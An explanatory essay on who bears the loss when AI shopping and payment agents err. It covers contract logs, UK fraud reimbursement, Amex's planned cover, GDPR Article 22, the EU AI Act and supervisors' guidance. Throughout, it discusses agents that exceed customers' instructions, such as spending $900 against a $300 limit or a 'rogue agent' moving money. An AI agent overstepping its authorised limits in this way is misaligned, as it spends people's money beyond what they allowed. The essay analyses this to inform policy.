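An article on Mondaq calls a purchase "misauthorized" when the customer delegated something to a genuine agent but the result isn't what the customer meant. The customer, shop, payment company and provider may each have a plausible account of what happened but only part of the evidence. Wagner and Mushahwar, in *Who Said 'Buy'?*, therefore advise companies to check whether their contracts give them access to an agent's logs and to the record of what the customer asked for.

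Even if the shopper has a strong claim against the provider, she may recover only part of her loss. Suppose she pays $20 a month for the agent, and the provider's terms limit damages to a year's fees. If a court upheld that limit, she could recover at most $240 of the extra $600.

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney said at a conference that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, though this was an opinion and not a rule. Banks want clearer rules. Six of them, including Bank of America and NatWest, described the current allocation of liability as "unclear and inefficient", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

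### The British rule on payments made by deceived customers

In an authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account. UK payment firms must reimburse the consumer in most cases, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving firms each bear half. If a fraudster tricks a customer into sending £20,000, her bank refunds her and recovers £10,000 from the bank that held the fraudster's account.

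This is more generous than the American treatment of a person who exceeds their authority, but it wouldn't cover the mixer, because nobody deceived the shopper and the shop is honest. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) says there is no guidance on who should bear the loss when an agent exceeds a spending limit or processes a fraudulent payment. It suggests only that regulators might follow the existing rule by analogy.

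The analogy is closest when a fraudster deceives the agent, because the money again goes to a criminal through a valid payment, although the fraudster has deceived the software and not the customer. It is much weaker when the agent simply overspends, because an honest shop's bank has done nothing to deserve half the loss, whereas a fraudster's bank arguably should have noticed him. The equal split also leaves out the agent's developer, who may have been best placed to prevent the mistake. Freshfields suggests that payment firms consider sharing the risk with developers by contract.

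### American Express's promise

American Express plans to cover some agent errors itself. The customer would need a US credit card issued by the company. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* also sets these conditions:

- The agent is registered with American Express and uses its developer kit.
- The agent has sent American Express the purchase instructions that the customer approved.
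- The purchase differs from those instructions.
- The customer has started a return with the shop, where possible.

If the approved instructions set a maximum of $300, the mixer should qualify for cover, which would include the full $900 and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused. The company may reject claims based on words it can't verify, such as "best" or "really nice", so the shopper who asked for "a good one" might get nothing.

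The cover Amex promised isn't available yet. The company still describes it as coming "in the future" and hasn't published full terms, although Kiplinger describes it as already on offer. In October 2026, Amex released a framework for recording what customers want, but it told a trade publication that the framework had no live integrations, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

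Musat reports that American Express also says it will protect merchants from chargebacks caused by agent errors. If neither the customer nor the merchant pays, American Express bears the loss unless it can recover the money from the developer. It therefore has a good reason to compare the $900 purchase with the $300 limit before approving the charge.

### Decisions that software may not make alone

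Liability rules determine who pays after a mistake. A few other laws require a person to take part in certain decisions, mostly those that use software to evaluate an individual.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan qualifies, but refusing a €60 refund usually wouldn't. Only people have this right, so it doesn't protect an incorporated restaurant chain.

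Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, permitted by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. It can therefore let software refuse a loan immediately and involve an employee only if the applicant objects. This safeguard is much weaker than an approval gate, because most people who are refused may never object. The UK relaxed its version of the article in 2025, but Freshfields notes that individuals there can still generally request human review.

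A company cannot always avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German credit agency SCHUFA had calculated the probability that an applicant would repay, and a bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. Under that reading, the agency could deny having decided anything, while the bank might be unable to explain the score.

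Under this reasoning, a person's signature doesn't take a decision outside Article 22 if the person simply follows the software. European data protection authorities similarly say in their guidance that reviewers must have the authority and competence to change the result. The court didn't set a maximum rate at which reviewers may agree with the software. A high rate proves little by itself, though planting errors would help a company tell careful agreement from habit.

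### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign the task to people with suitable training and authority.

Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a distance, is the only use for which Article 14 requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, and two people usually have to agree. A benefits office could comply with Article 14 without approving each decision, by monitoring its software and having a reliable way to intervene, though Article 22 of the GDPR might require more.

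Most of the systems that pay bills and refunds fall outside the high-risk category. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count.

| Use | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Paying supplier invoices, issuing refunds and sending reminders, as Fennick's agent does | No |
| Judging whether an individual is creditworthy | Yes, except when the purpose is to detect financial fraud |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life or health insurance | Yes |
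| Handling pet or spoiled-food claims, as Allianz does | No |
| Refusing private health insurance claims, as Cigna does | Probably not, because the entry covers risk and pricing |
| Granting, reducing or reclaiming public benefits | Yes, when a public authority or someone acting for it uses the system |

Robodebt seems to belong in the last row, but its simple averaging formula might not meet the Act's definition of an AI system. The omission of private health claims is harder to justify. The Act lists only the pricing of health insurance, although wrongly refusing a claim can hurt a patient more than charging a slightly high premium.

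A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

### What supervisors have said

Financial supervisors have published more advice than rules about AI agents. Some of their older binding rules apply whether or not the company uses AI.

| Body | Relevant measure | Legal force |
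|---|---|---|
| FCA (UK) | Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers | Binding, but not written for agents |
| MAS, Singapore's central bank | Guidelines on managing AI risk, proposed in November 2025 | Guidance |
| IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator | Governance framework for AI agents, January 2026 | Voluntary |
| FINRA, which oversees US brokers | Section on AI agents in its annual report, December 2025 | Guidance alongside binding supervision rules |

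IMDA's framework comes closest to describing an approval gate, because it recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns that reviewers may trust a reliable system too readily. Under MAS's proposed guidelines, which also cover agents, human oversight should match the risk. FINRA suggests that brokers consider where to keep a person in the loop. None of these documents sets an amount above which a person must approve a payment.

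The FCA has said it will rely on existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI. Freshfields thinks the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to protect customers from foreseeable harm, could sometimes lead a firm to restrict AI agents' access altogether. But the duty might also require firms to accommodate customers who want to use agents, so two careful firms could reach opposite conclusions. A parliamentary committee has recommended that the FCA explain what it expects from the senior managers whom UK rules hold responsible for harm caused by AI.

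US officials have been less specific. Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, declined to take a position when a senator asked who should be responsible if a rogue agent moved a consumer's money, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Congress in September that AI developers should be liable for what they build, but his statement didn't change the law. National Law Review reports that regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions on agents and indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

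On 16 November 2026, financial officials in two countries asked how an institution can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026).

### Whether the party that sets the threshold pays

Under Article 4A, Fennick has little chance of making its bank bear the loss from a wrong supplier payment. The company therefore has good reason to set its agent's approval threshold carefully, and there is little need for a law to set it.

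Consumer agents are different because the provider often decides when the software asks for confirmation, while the user pays for its mistakes. Goodwin points out that having users review the terms before each purchase would reduce the risk but make the product less attractive.

The break-even formula illustrates how far this could distort the threshold. Suppose each confirmation costs the user 50 cents in time and annoyance, 0.5% of purchases are wrong, the user catches 70% of the errors when asked, and 60% of the money is unrecoverable. Asking is then worthwhile for purchases above about $240. Now suppose the provider also loses 50 cents of business each time it interrupts a user, but bears only a tenth of the loss from wrong purchases. Its best threshold is about $2,400, so it wouldn't ask about the $900 mixer. If it bears none of the loss, no purchase is large enough to justify asking.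 A provider that cares about its reputation would ask more often, but users may not realise that a different setting would have prevented the mistake.

Making providers liable for every overspend would largely correct this, but they might ask for confirmation so often that users stopped reading the requests, and users would have less reason to give clear instructions. Limiting liability to clear breaches, such as spending $900 against a recorded limit of $300, would avoid much of this because nobody would have to guess what the user meant. Putting the loss on banks would work less well, since they don't control when an agent asks for confirmation. They could add their own confirmations, but they might simply block agents, as some already do without that liability.

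The loss from a wrong refusal also falls on someone who didn't set the rule. The laws that require a person to be involved, such as Article 22 and the US state laws on medical refusals, don't cover most everyday disputes. If Fennick's agent wrongly refuses a $60 refund, the shopper can dispute the charge with her card issuer, but few laws require anyone at Fennick to look at her claim.
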